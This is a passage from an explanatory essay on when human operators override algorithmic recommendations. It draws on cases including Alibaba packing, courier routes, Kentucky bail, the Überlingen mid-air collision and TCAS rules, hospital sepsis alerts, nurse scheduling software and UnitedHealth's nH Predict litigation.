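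This is probably because a new product has little sales history for the software to learn from, so the merchant's knowledge matters more. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers could improve forecasts by overriding the model when past data were limited or conditions uncertain, but could do harm when they faced pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. A retailer that looked only at the average might ban all overrides, when it would do better to keep them for new products.

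*Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that overrides also slowed packing in Alibaba's warehouses, where software prescribes a box for each order and the sequence in which to pack the items. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. When they switched boxes, they chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time, according to slides published by Dinalog, a Dutch logistics institute.

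Sun and colleagues distinguish two types of departure from the software's instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the software doesn't and finds a better solution. In a "complexity deviation", the worker is unwilling or unable to carry out the instructions exactly. For example, the items may not fit in the recommended box, or the worker may be able to fit them in with some effort but just prefer a larger one. The worker takes a larger box in both cases, so a record of box sizes wouldn't show the reason.

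The researchers then changed the software to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjust the instructions in advance. Alibaba assigned orders at random to the old or the new version. For the packages the new version targeted, the rate of switching to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Because the assignment was random, easier orders are unlikely to explain the improvement. An ambulance service could also learn from its overrides. If dispatchers keep rejecting hospital A on Friday nights, the service should find out why and, if the dispatchers are right, change what the software recommends.

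### Drivers who leave the planned route

*Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023) describes experienced delivery drivers who know their area and customers firsthand and often leave the planned route, possibly using more fuel and time. A driver might, for example, avoid streets near schools in the morning or visit offices when someone is there to take the parcel.

In *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (2025), Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul used six months of records, covering 1.4 million deliveries, to examine how couriers in Shanghai choose their next stop. They predicted travel times from past deliveries and calculated the quickest route through each courier's remaining stops, recalculating it after every stop. Couriers went to the next stop on this route only 47% of the time. The figure was 65% with two parcels left, when choosing at random would give 50%, and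 below 30% with 14 or more left.

Most of all, couriers preferred to go somewhere close. Other things being equal, they would pass over the stop on the quickest route if it was more than 37% further away, in both distance and time, than another stop. In the median case, the predicted travel time for the route they chose was 54% longer than for the quickest route. Actual travel times also exceeded predictions, by a median of 51%. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take this to suggest that couriers didn't have better traffic information than the model.

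That conclusion is less certain than the finding about nearby stops. The researchers calculated the routes afterwards and don't know what navigation software the couriers used, so the couriers may never have seen the routes they supposedly rejected. The measured time between stops also includes handing over the parcel, so a slow lift would look like slow driving. A courier may also accept a longer route to reach an office before it closes. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite an earlier finding by Mao and colleagues that drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster.

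Delivery records typically contain the order of the stops but not the driver's reasons. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) notes that a driver's sequence might reflect information on the ground, navigational considerations or "merely a preference". Accommodating even a preference may add little time. In an example from *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024), which uses Amazon's data, the quickest route takes 172 minutes and one similar to Amazon's own takes 174.5.

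### Bail recommendations and the cost of being wrong

People may follow a recommendation because it gives them information or because it protects them if things go wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to separate these motives using about 131,000 bail cases from Kentucky. After an arrest there, a court officer described the case to a judge by telephone, and within minutes the judge decided whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could also tell the judge the defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), which came from a checklist that mostly covered criminal history.

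A law that took effect in June 2011 made release without money bail the recommendation for every defendant at low or moderate risk, but did not change how risk was calculated. Judges could already learn the risk level, so if recommendations affect them only by informing them about risk, the law should not have changed their decisions. If a recommendation also protects judges from blame when a released defendant commits a crime or misses court, they should have become more lenient.

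Judges became more lenient after the law. Before it, 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants avoided money bail. That share rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so some of the increase might come from judges who had previously ignored them.

Albright estimated how often judges had already used risk levels before the law by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Defendants just below this boundary were 7.9 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it before the law, and 9.9 points more likely afterwards. The ratio suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, she puts the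 effect of the recommendation at 4.6 to 6.2 points for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk, an increase of 30% to 40% over the baseline of 16%.

She also looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had none of the risk factors on the checklist. Judges hardly needed a risk level to see that these defendants were low-risk, yet the defendants' chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

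These results fit the idea that judges face milder consequences for being wrong when a recommendation supports their decision, but Albright infers this from the decisions and doesn't measure the consequences directly. Judges may also have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted. They are less likely to have complied to avoid the effort of an override, since they only had to give the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

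The public may blame a judge when a released defendant commits a crime, but it rarely learns that a judge has jailed someone needlessly. Judges who fear blame will therefore tend to be too strict. A recommendation to release can offset this by giving them some protection from blame.

Although the recommendation had a large effect, judges still often overrode it. Adding 15 points to 31% gives 46%, so they apparently refused lenient bail to more than half of the defendants for whom the law recommended it.

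### Why an override rate says little

Suppose two ambulance services each receive 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are for a hospital that has closed. Dispatchers at the first service override exactly those 50. Dispatchers at the second also override 50, but only five of those are for the closed hospital, so they send 45 patients on needless detours and another 45 to the closed hospital. Both services have an override rate of 5%, so the rate doesn't show whether dispatchers overrode the right recommendations. Compliance rates have the same weakness, both for dispatchers and for pilots who receive collision warnings.

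The override rate also depends on how much pressure operators are under to comply. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a second-hand account in a newsletter, describes managers who bypassed Amazon's staffing software. Some complained that after a brief slowdown in packages, it recommended staffing cuts that didn't suit conditions on the floor. The newsletter quotes a planning document in which Amazon calls enforcement its "highest-leverage mechanism". If enforcement works, overrides will become rarer even if the recommendations don't improve.

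Comparing outcomes can mislead because operators don't choose at random which recommendations to override. In a hypothetical example, dispatchers follow the software for 900 stable patients, of whom nine die, and 100 critical patients, of whom 15 die. They override it for 20 stable patients, none of whom die, and 80 critical patients, of whom eight die. The death rate is 2.4% when they follow the software and 8% when they override it, so overriding looks more than three times as deadly. Yet among critical patients, 15% die when dispatchers follow the software and 10% when they override it. Statisticians call this problem selection. Sorting patients by severity helps, but a dispatcher may also react to something that the records don't contain.

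Override records also can't show what would have happened under the option not taken. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so a judge who overrides a recommendation to release never finds out whether the defendant would have appeared. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method for evaluating bail decisions despite this gap. They estimate that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. An average across all the judges would be a poor guide to how the remaining 10% performed.

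Like Green's evidence on risk scores, these estimates concern predictions, so they provide little evidence about a dispatcher who has confirmed a closure. The missing outcome also matters less when the option was unavailable. If the service can establish that A's entrance was shut, it doesn't need to know how the patient would have fared there.

### Telling a missing fact from a preference

To establish that, the service needs a record of what the dispatcher knew. Albright's data include each judge's decision but not what the judge and the officer discussed. Even the judge's stated reason might have revealed little about what the judge knew, because "flight risk" could mean that the defendant had bought a plane ticket or only that the judge had a bad feeling about him.

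A useful log would therefore require the fact behind the reason, how the operator learned it and when. In the invented ambulance case, two overrides of the same recommendation might look like this:

| What the log records | Missing fact | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | Hospital A, open, last updated at 11:10 | Hospital A, open, last updated at 11:10 |
| Dispatcher's reason | Emergency entrance shut | B usually treats such patients faster |
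| Source and time | Radio message from a crew at A, 14:02 | Experience |
| Whether the software had this information | No | Partly, through average waiting times |
| Decision and time | Sent to B, 14:03 | Sent to B, 14:03 |
| Later check | A confirms that it shut the entrance at 13:55 | Compare waiting times across many similar cases |

The service can check the first reason by calling the hospital, but it can't verify the second from one case. Many similar entries might show that the dispatchers are right about B. The form planned for ambulance crews in Rwanda, with space for another hospital and a reason, would record only part of this information.

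The log also has to preserve what the screen displayed. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the correct scores for old calls, but they couldn't reproduce the fault, so their test relied on saved copies of the scores that workers saw. The log should include the age of each input too, because it may show whether a fact was missing from the software's inputs or was included but given less weight than the operator gave it. In the second case, the operator and the software differ in judgement, even if the operator calls it local knowledge.

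Operators may learn which reasons managers accept. If only a closure excuses an override, some dispatchers will report a closure when they simply preferred another option. Requiring them to record the source and time of the information makes this harder because someone can check those details, and checking a random sample would probably be enough to discourage it. To keep overriding easy, the software can automatically record the times and what the display showed, and the dispatcher can add the rest once the patient is on the way.

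A log that records only overrides will miss cases in which a dispatcher knew that hospital A was shut and sent the patient there anyway. To find them, the service would have to take a random sample of the recommendations that dispatchers followed, check whether the hospital was open, and ask what the dispatcher had heard. It should also record override requests that supervisors refuse. In Allegheny County's figures, a call that a worker wanted to drop but a supervisor insisted on investigating would presumably look the same as one where the worker agreed with the tool.

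## Aircraft collision warnings that contradict the controller

Override records rarely show what an operator knew when they made a decision. After an air crash, investigators can often find out from recordings of the flight data and the crew's words. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, an air traffic controller told the crew of a passenger jet to descend, while the jet's collision warning system issued an instruction to climb. The crew followed the controller and hit another jet, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

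### How the warning system works

The computer was part of TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which works without ground equipment or the controller. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), explains the system in detail. TCAS sends out radio signals, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The computer calculates each aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes, and uses the antenna to determine its direction. Every second, it updates its prediction of when that aircraft will be closest to its own.

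Above 20,000 feet, a crew on a dangerous path hears "traffic, traffic" about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. They should look for the other aircraft but not yet manoeuvre. At about 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed order, usually to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate by radio, so one crew receives "climb" and the other "descend" at almost the same moment.

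The pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, which they must fly themselves. If the danger persists, TCAS can call for a faster climb or descent, and under some conditions it can reverse both advisories. Once the danger is over, the crew hears "clear of conflict".

TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. In 2002, no active link sent its advisories to controllers, so they learned of one only if a pilot reported it by radio.

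### The last fifty seconds at Überlingen

A Tupolev with 69 people on board was flying west at 36,000 feet, and a Boeing cargo jet with two pilots was flying north at the same altitude. The control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. One controller was handling all its traffic because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was working two screens and two radio frequencies while trying to use a faulty telephone system to arrange an Airbus's landing at Friedrichshafen.

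Maintenance work had also disabled a visual alert that would have warned the Zurich controller roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but couldn't get through. The Zurich controller had to order a descent by 21:33:49 to separate the aircraft by the required 1,000 feet in time, but he gave the order one minute after that.

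BFU reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders, the radio recordings and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer:

| Time (seconds to collision) | Tupolev crew | Boeing crew | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 (50) | Hear "traffic, traffic", having already seen the Boeing | Hear "traffic, traffic" while the copilot is away from his seat | Has not yet acted on the conflict |
| 21:34:49 (43) | Prepare to descend as the controller speaks | Can hear the instruction to the Tupolev | Tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
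| 21:34:56 (36) | Begin to descend and receive "climb, climb" | Receive "descend, descend" and obey | Knows of neither advisory |
| 21:35:03 (29) | Acknowledge the controller and keep descending | Keep descending | Repeats his instruction |
| 21:35:10 (22) | Keep descending | Receive "increase descent" and obey | Still believes the Boeing is at 36,000 feet |
| 21:35:19 (13) | Do not react to the Boeing's report | Report a "TCAS descent" | Does not hear it while dealing with the Airbus |
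| 21:35:24 (8) | Receive "increase climb" but keep descending | Keep descending | Is not watching when the radar shows the Boeing's descent |
| 21:35:32 (0) | Collide at 34,890 feet | Collide at 34,890 feet | Returns to the two aircraft too late |

The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for over a minute. When the climb advisory sounded, the copilot said, "It says climb." The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller's second instruction ended the discussion. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

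The Boeing's captain began to descend within about two seconds of the advisory. He was alone at the controls and the radio channel was busy, so 23 seconds passed before the crew reported the descent. Both pilots started speaking at once, which made the start of the report unintelligible, and the rest coincided with a call from the Airbus on the controller's other frequency. The radar image had updated at 21:35:12, but it showed the Boeing only 100 feet lower, which was within the normal tolerance, and the next update came eight seconds before the collision.

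TCAS didn't reverse its advisories to a descent for the Tupolev and a climb for the Boeing. The version on both aircraft could do this only if the Tupolev was already more than 100 feet below the Boeing, but the two were descending at nearly the same rate, less than 100 feet apart in altitude.

The Boeing descended about 1,100 feet before the collision. If the Tupolev's crew had ignored both instructions and stayed level, the Boeing would probably have passed several hundred feet below them.

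### Who was responsible?

By law, the BFU investigates accidents to prevent others and does not assign blame or liability. It named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the advisory. It listed unclear TCAS rules and staffing practices in Zurich as systemic causes. These findings concern causal responsibility, while blame also depends on what each person knew and could have done.

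The instructor was in command, although the pilot he was supervising was flying the aircraft. BFU offers three possible reasons why he heard the TCAS advisory but followed the controller. He may have trusted controllers highly, doubted that TCAS entitled him to disobey one, or not known that the Boeing's crew would normally receive the opposite advisory. BFU couldn't determine which of these applied, but it believes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

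He therefore knew less than a dispatcher who has confirmed that hospital A is shut. He had two contradictory instructions and could not check either by looking outside, because at night nobody could judge the Boeing's altitude accurately by its lights. The copilot raised the right objection twice, but he had no official role on that flight and the instructor had already decided. His objections were a form of escalation, which failed because the person with the authority to settle the conflict did not take them up.

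The BFU printed objections from three countries in the appendices to its report. Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the climb advisory, because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had reported traffic above them at 36,000. This may help explain why they kept descending, but according to the TCAS data, they were still close to 36,000 feet when the first advisory sounded.

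Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision because they heard the controller's instructions to the Tupolev. But if the Boeing's captain had climbed because of those instructions, and the Tupolev's crew had then obeyed TCAS, both aircraft would have been climbing. A pilot who departs from an advisory has to guess whether the other pilot will do the same.

Switzerland wanted BFU to add a third immediate cause: the Tupolev was still descending at about 1,900 feet per minute when it passed 35,000 feet, the altitude the controller had assigned. So its crew didn't follow the controller's instruction exactly either. BFU suggests this may be because they understood it as an emergency manoeuvre, not a routine change of altitude. Switzerland also cited a simulation in which the first advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them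 accurately.

Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, thought BFU's conclusions focused too much on individuals and too little on the organisation around the controller. Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, raises a similar concern. Johnson found little in BFU's report about how managers should assess the risks before such extensive maintenance work. He also concluded that the Swiss organisations had missed opportunities to learn from two earlier incidents with similarities to the events before the collision. On this account, the controller did make mistakes, but managers had left him with very little protection against making them.

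### A warning from Japan, and unclear rules

A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the other aircraft, a DC-10, to descend. The 747's captain continued to descend, as the controller had instructed, while the DC-10's crew followed TCAS. It was daylight, and the pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but the violent manoeuvre this required injured about 100 people on the 747.

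The rules were still unclear when the Überlingen crews took off. Procedures published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, described TCAS as a system to assist pilots, and nothing in them was to prevent pilots from "exercising their best judgement and full authority". A separate ICAO document warned pilots not to manoeuvre against an advisory, but it consisted mainly of technical specifications. The procedures for pilots did not cover what to do when an advisory contradicted a controller's instruction.

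The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller had priority. But it also required pilots to follow an advisory that conflicted with a controller's clearance, unless they were using their emergency authority. The BFU considers "backup" misleading because TCAS is a last line of defence for when the controller has already failed to keep aircraft safely apart.

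The Tupolev's manual was no clearer. It described visual observation and correctly following controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and a table listed the response to an advisory as a recommendation. Elsewhere, it prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. Once the crew had an instruction to descend and an advisory to climb, they could not satisfy both provisions. Porter and colleagues consider this kind of conflict between duties unfair to the person who must carry them out.

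Training may also have made a difference. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to advisories in a simulator, and their employer based its training on American guidance that BFU considered clear. The Tupolev's pilots had completed a TCAS course and passed its test but had not practised in a simulator. Their employer said they had never experienced a TCAS event in flight.

### The rule today

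Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories regardless of what the controller says. It proposed more detailed wording in 2004. Provision SERA.11014 of the European Union's rules of the air contains the same main elements and closely matches ICAO's current procedures.

A pilot must respond to a resolution advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. The Tupolev's manual already covered one such exception by giving ground proximity warnings priority over TCAS. The pilot may refuse an unsafe advisory without asking anyone.

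Even if a pilot refuses an advisory, the rule separately forbids manoeuvring against its direction. If one pilot stays level and the other follows TCAS, the vertical distance between the aircraft still grows. If one pilot flies opposite to the advisory, as happened at Überlingen, that distance may not grow at all.

The pilot must tell the controller about any advisory that requires departing from the controller's instructions, as soon as the crew's workload permits. Once the conflict is over, the pilot must promptly return to the previous clearance and report having done so. The pilot gives notice after acting, but here the pilot is following a machine instead of a person's instruction.

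Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. That transfer happens when the aircraft leaves its clearance to follow the advisory or when the pilot reports the advisory. The controller becomes responsible again in either of two ways:

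- The crew reports that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, and the controller acknowledges the report.
- The crew reports that the aircraft is resuming its clearance, and the controller acknowledges this and issues a different clearance, which the crew acknowledges.

Much of this transfer was already in ICAO's procedures in 2002. As worded, they ended the Zurich controller's responsibility for separating the Boeing from the Tupolev when the Boeing began its TCAS descent. But he didn't know this, and continued to direct the Tupolev. The ban on interfering did not apply, because it took effect only when a pilot reported an advisory, and the Tupolev's crew never reported theirs. BFU therefore also recommended that ICAO develop a way to send advisories to controllers automatically.

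The American guidance of 2001 also stated that a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe operation". This seems fair if the crew has a free choice and clear training, but less so if the employer's manual gives priority to the controller's instructions.

### Judging whether a crew obeyed

An aircraft's movement alone is a poor guide to whether its crew obeyed an advisory, and the result can depend heavily on when the movement is measured. Eight seconds after the advisory at Überlingen, the Boeing was descending at less than 400 feet per minute according to the TCAS data, although these figures lag slightly behind the aircraft's movement. It reached the required 1,500 feet per minute only after about 12 seconds, yet BFU judged that the crew had reacted correctly. A climbing aircraft also keeps rising for a moment after its pilot starts to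 obey a descend advisory.

Such data can't show a pilot's reasons either. A crew that appears to disobey may have followed a controller, seen the other aircraft, had a safety reason to refuse, or misread the display. Cockpit recordings or interviews could help distinguish these explanations, though the BFU had the Tupolev's recordings and still couldn't tell why the instructor preferred the controller's instruction.

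### Why TCAS has priority

Part of the case for TCAS is that its information is newer than the controller's. It updated its prediction every second, while the controller's radar image updated every 12 seconds. TCAS also issues an advisory only after the usual methods of keeping aircraft apart have failed or proved inadequate, so by then the controller's understanding of the situation may well be wrong.

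TCAS also coordinates the two aircraft. The Zurich controller gave a sensible instruction to one crew without knowing that the other had an advisory to move the same way. Even a pilot with good judgement could not have known this, and BFU concludes that pilots have no better basis for a decision than TCAS.

Finally, pilots have almost no time to ask the controller. The aircraft at Überlingen were approaching each other at about 365 metres per second and had roughly 36 seconds left when the advisories sounded. The BFU argues that consulting the controller at that stage would defeat the purpose of TCAS. In the earlier model, this is a case where waiting is so harmful that escalation is never the best choice.

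The first of these reasons favors the human over the software when a dispatch system recommends a hospital that closed ten minutes ago. The dispatcher knows about the closure, while the software, like the Zurich controller, is giving instructions based on outdated information. The shortage of time is then a reason to let the dispatcher override the software immediately.

Coordination may still matter in an ambulance service. If several dispatchers hear that A is shut and all send their patients to B, B may become overcrowded. Software that distributes patients across the city could prevent this, but only if its list shows the closure. The dispatcher should therefore report the override quickly so that the service can correct the list and the software can redirect the other ambulances.

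Even TCAS should take priority over the controller only while its equipment is reliable. The Tupolev's manual advised crews not to switch the system on in a cabin colder than −15°C, because the display might not work properly.

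## What hospital and insurance staff report about overriding

Pilots have a written rule for when to obey a collision warning and when they may refuse it, but many nurses and insurance workers say that they and their employers disagree about whether they may override the software at all.

### Two sepsis alerts

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She had 15 years' experience with cancer patients and was sure the alert was wrong. "I know a septic patient when I see one," she told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted by PJ Media (2023). *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of the *Journal*'s June 2023 article, reports that she thought the algorithm was not accounting for the patient's leukaemia.

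Beebe said hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol after an alert. She needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she believed she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this cost him money and put him at risk of infection. The test came back negative.

UC Davis gave the *Journal* a different account of its rules. It said it recommends the protocol but does not require it, and disciplines nurses only for overrides "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who strongly disagrees with an alert should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. This does not settle whether she may skip the test before the doctor answers.

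Beebe was right about this patient, but that doesn't mean she should have been free to skip the test. Leukaemia doesn't rule out sepsis and makes serious infections more likely, so this case was closer to a disagreement of judgement than to the case of a closed hospital. A needless blood test also does much less harm than untreated sepsis. If the test does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 100, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 100/101, so a nurse should draw blood unless she is more than 99% sure that the alert is wrong.

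Such a threshold allows up to 99 needless tests for every real case. The harm from a needless test should include the delay to other patients, and if that raises the harm to 5 units, the threshold falls to about 95%. False alarms seem to be common. Nurses in Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* describe a barrage of them, including emergency alerts set off by a bowel movement. Beebe said it was hard to tell which alerts were accurate.

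Compliance is more dangerous when the protocol calls for treatment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* describes a sepsis alert at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, that reportedly prompted staff to give intravenous fluids to a dialysis patient. People on dialysis often cannot clear extra fluid, so a rapid infusion can harm them. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal, the patient received a slow infusion instead, but only after a doctor intervened. Escalation worked partly because the doctor happened to be nearby.

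Some hospitals use software that takes nurses' worries into account. Becker's Hospital Review describes Concern, a system from Columbia University that scores patients' risk from how often nurses check on them and from notes such as "seems off". Early results suggest it warns of deterioration 5 to 26 hours sooner than traditional methods. But a high score may not be independent confirmation of a nurse's worry, because her worry may have produced the score.

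### Who can change a nurse's schedule?

HCA Healthcare, the largest for-profit hospital group in the United States, schedules nurses with Timpani, software it built with the data company Palantir. According to *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* in Becker's Hospital Review, HCA said in 2023 that Timpani generated schedules from nurses' roles and preferences and predicted patient numbers, and that a manager then reviewed them. HCA said this had cut the time needed to make a schedule from 10–20 hours a month to one hour. The saving could mean that the schedules need little correction, or that managers now check them less thoroughly.

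The operator here is whoever can accept or change the schedule. The nurses on the ward may know that it leaves too few people for the evening rush, but they need someone else to change it.

Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse at an HCA hospital in Sarasota, Florida, told WUSF (*HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm*, 2026) that Timpani had cut the number of staff at the start of a shift. It also created partial shifts for agency nurses, which added staff at quiet times and left gaps at busy ones. She said nurses often pushed back and that patients were waiting longer for care.

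She was speaking at a protest on 2 December 2026 organised by National Nurses United (NNU), the largest American union of registered nurses. The union cited its own survey of 256 Timpani users, who said the software made understaffed shifts more likely. Its members had a bargaining interest in making the complaint, because contract talks were beginning at 18 HCA facilities, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). A union leader also alleged that the app led to wrongful discipline. Palantir had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said its software helps hospitals improve operations and prevents deaths.

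The AI Now Institute, a policy research centre critical of the AI industry, published interviews with nurses in November 2026. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a fictional nurse who spends a week looking for someone able to override her schedule. She is a composite of several nurses' experiences, so her story isn't evidence that any one hospital works this way.

According to El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the researchers call Luke, said that nobody at his facility could change a published schedule. A team in Nashville controlled the schedule, and staff could reach that team only through the app. Other nurses described six shifts in a row, requests for days off that were ignored, and a badly understaffed shift in intensive care.

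HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it. It also said that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences and can swap shifts in the app. This doesn't fully address the complaint about staffing, because swapping shifts doesn't add nurses to a ward that is short of them.

Luke and HCA could both be describing the system accurately. A local manager might have the authority to change the schedule but never use it, or might not have told the staff about it. Luke's facility might also be an exception. National Nurses United's *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir* also claims that an "anonymous office in Nashville" has replaced local managers in staffing decisions, but this adds little independent support because Luke belongs to the same union. HCA could help settle the matter by publishing how often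 local managers change a schedule and how often anyone refuses their changes.

Timpani forecasts staffing needs 30 days ahead, which leaves plenty of time to ask Nashville about a gap next month. But when a nurse calls in sick an hour before a night shift, the ward needs someone nearby who can authorise a replacement.

### Keeping to a predicted number of days

In insurance, the dispute is about performance targets. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

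In November 2023, the news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth had pressed its staff to follow these estimates. STAT's summary, published by Online Journalism Awards, describes a company-wide target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. Employees who did not follow the predictions closely risked being fired, even though the company had repeatedly called the algorithm only a guide.

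Such a target can discourage overrides without forbidding any. Suppose a case manager has ten patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and must keep the total within 1% of 200 days. One patient develops an infection and needs five more days. Approving them would put the manager three days over the limit, unless other patients leave early. The manager may be certain the patient needs the extra days and still have a reason to refuse them. In the earlier model, this is a penalty for overriding even when the operator is right.

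UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, told The Minnesota Star Tribune for *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) that medical directors make its coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria. It said its care support team uses the naviHealth tool to suggest care and help patients and families plan. Medical directors could make the final decision even if the staff who prepared the case had been under pressure. A medical director who sees only a recommendation to end care may not learn that the case manager wanted to extend it.

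Patients and their families sued in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The complaint alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time, but only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 18 patients probably should have had coverage, but we can't infer much about the 9,980 who didn't appeal, because people with strong cases may be more likely to try. Some social media posts are therefore wrong to call 90% the algorithm's error rate.

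In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law barred most of the claims, but he let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in a contract. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. But she refused a request for documents about naviHealth employees' incentives to use it, according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026). Those documents might have been the most direct evidence of what happened to staff who departed from an estimate.

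The case is still at an early stage. UnitedHealth asked last summer to add a new defence, and the plaintiffs objected that the request was more than a year late (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). The magistrate judge allowed the new defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). By October, the court had neither certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs represent other patients as well, nor decided whether the allegations were true. Since the remaining claims concern what UnitedHealth promised its customers, the case could end without establishing how free its staff were to override the estimates.

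### Surveys of nurses

Several surveys have asked nurses about overriding, but none gives a dependable estimate for nurses in general:

| Source | Who took part | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Becker's Hospital Review, on an NNU survey | 1,042 registered nurses | 24% said AI had prompted choices they thought bad for patients. Of those, 17% could override it, 31% could not and 34% needed permission |
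| National Nurses United, early 2024 | Over 2,300 registered nurses and union members | Where hospitals used such tools, 29% could not change software-generated assessments such as pain scores, and 40% could not change scores predicting a patient's outcome or complications |
| Wells and Park, April to September 2026 | 16 nurses in focus groups and about 60 at a workshop, all NNU members | Some found nobody who could change a schedule |
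| TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, on a Black Book survey | 202 nurses in August 2026 | 38% felt safe overriding AI |

In the survey of 1,042 nurses, the percentages on permission to override the software are based on only about 250 people. About 43 of them said they could override it, and about 78 said they couldn't.

NNU has a stake in the results. It campaigns for laws that would require more nurses per patient, and *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) calls it one of the earliest and most forceful union critics of AI at work. Nurses who resent the software may also be more likely to answer a union's questions about it. HCA, which has its own interest in defending a system it helped design, dismissed the AI Now interviews as the comments of 16 people affiliated with a union. Wells and Park accept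 that they can't tell how common these experiences are.

Black Book Research is a market research firm with no evident stake in nurses' contracts. TechTarget doesn't say how the firm recruited its 202 nurses or who paid for the survey. Even if Black Book had chosen them at random, the margin of error on the 38% would be about 7 percentage points either way. The other 62% didn't necessarily feel unsafe, since some may have been unsure or never had a reason to override anything.

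Individual accounts are better evidence of how a rule can work than of how often it causes trouble. Beebe's account shows that at least one experienced nurse thought she needed permission, and that this belief affected what she did. It can't show how many of her colleagues thought the same or whether nurses judge sepsis better than the algorithm. Reporters probably hear more from nurses who correctly doubted an alert than from nurses who wanted to dismiss one that proved right, but the hospital's records would include both.

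### Authority on paper and in practice

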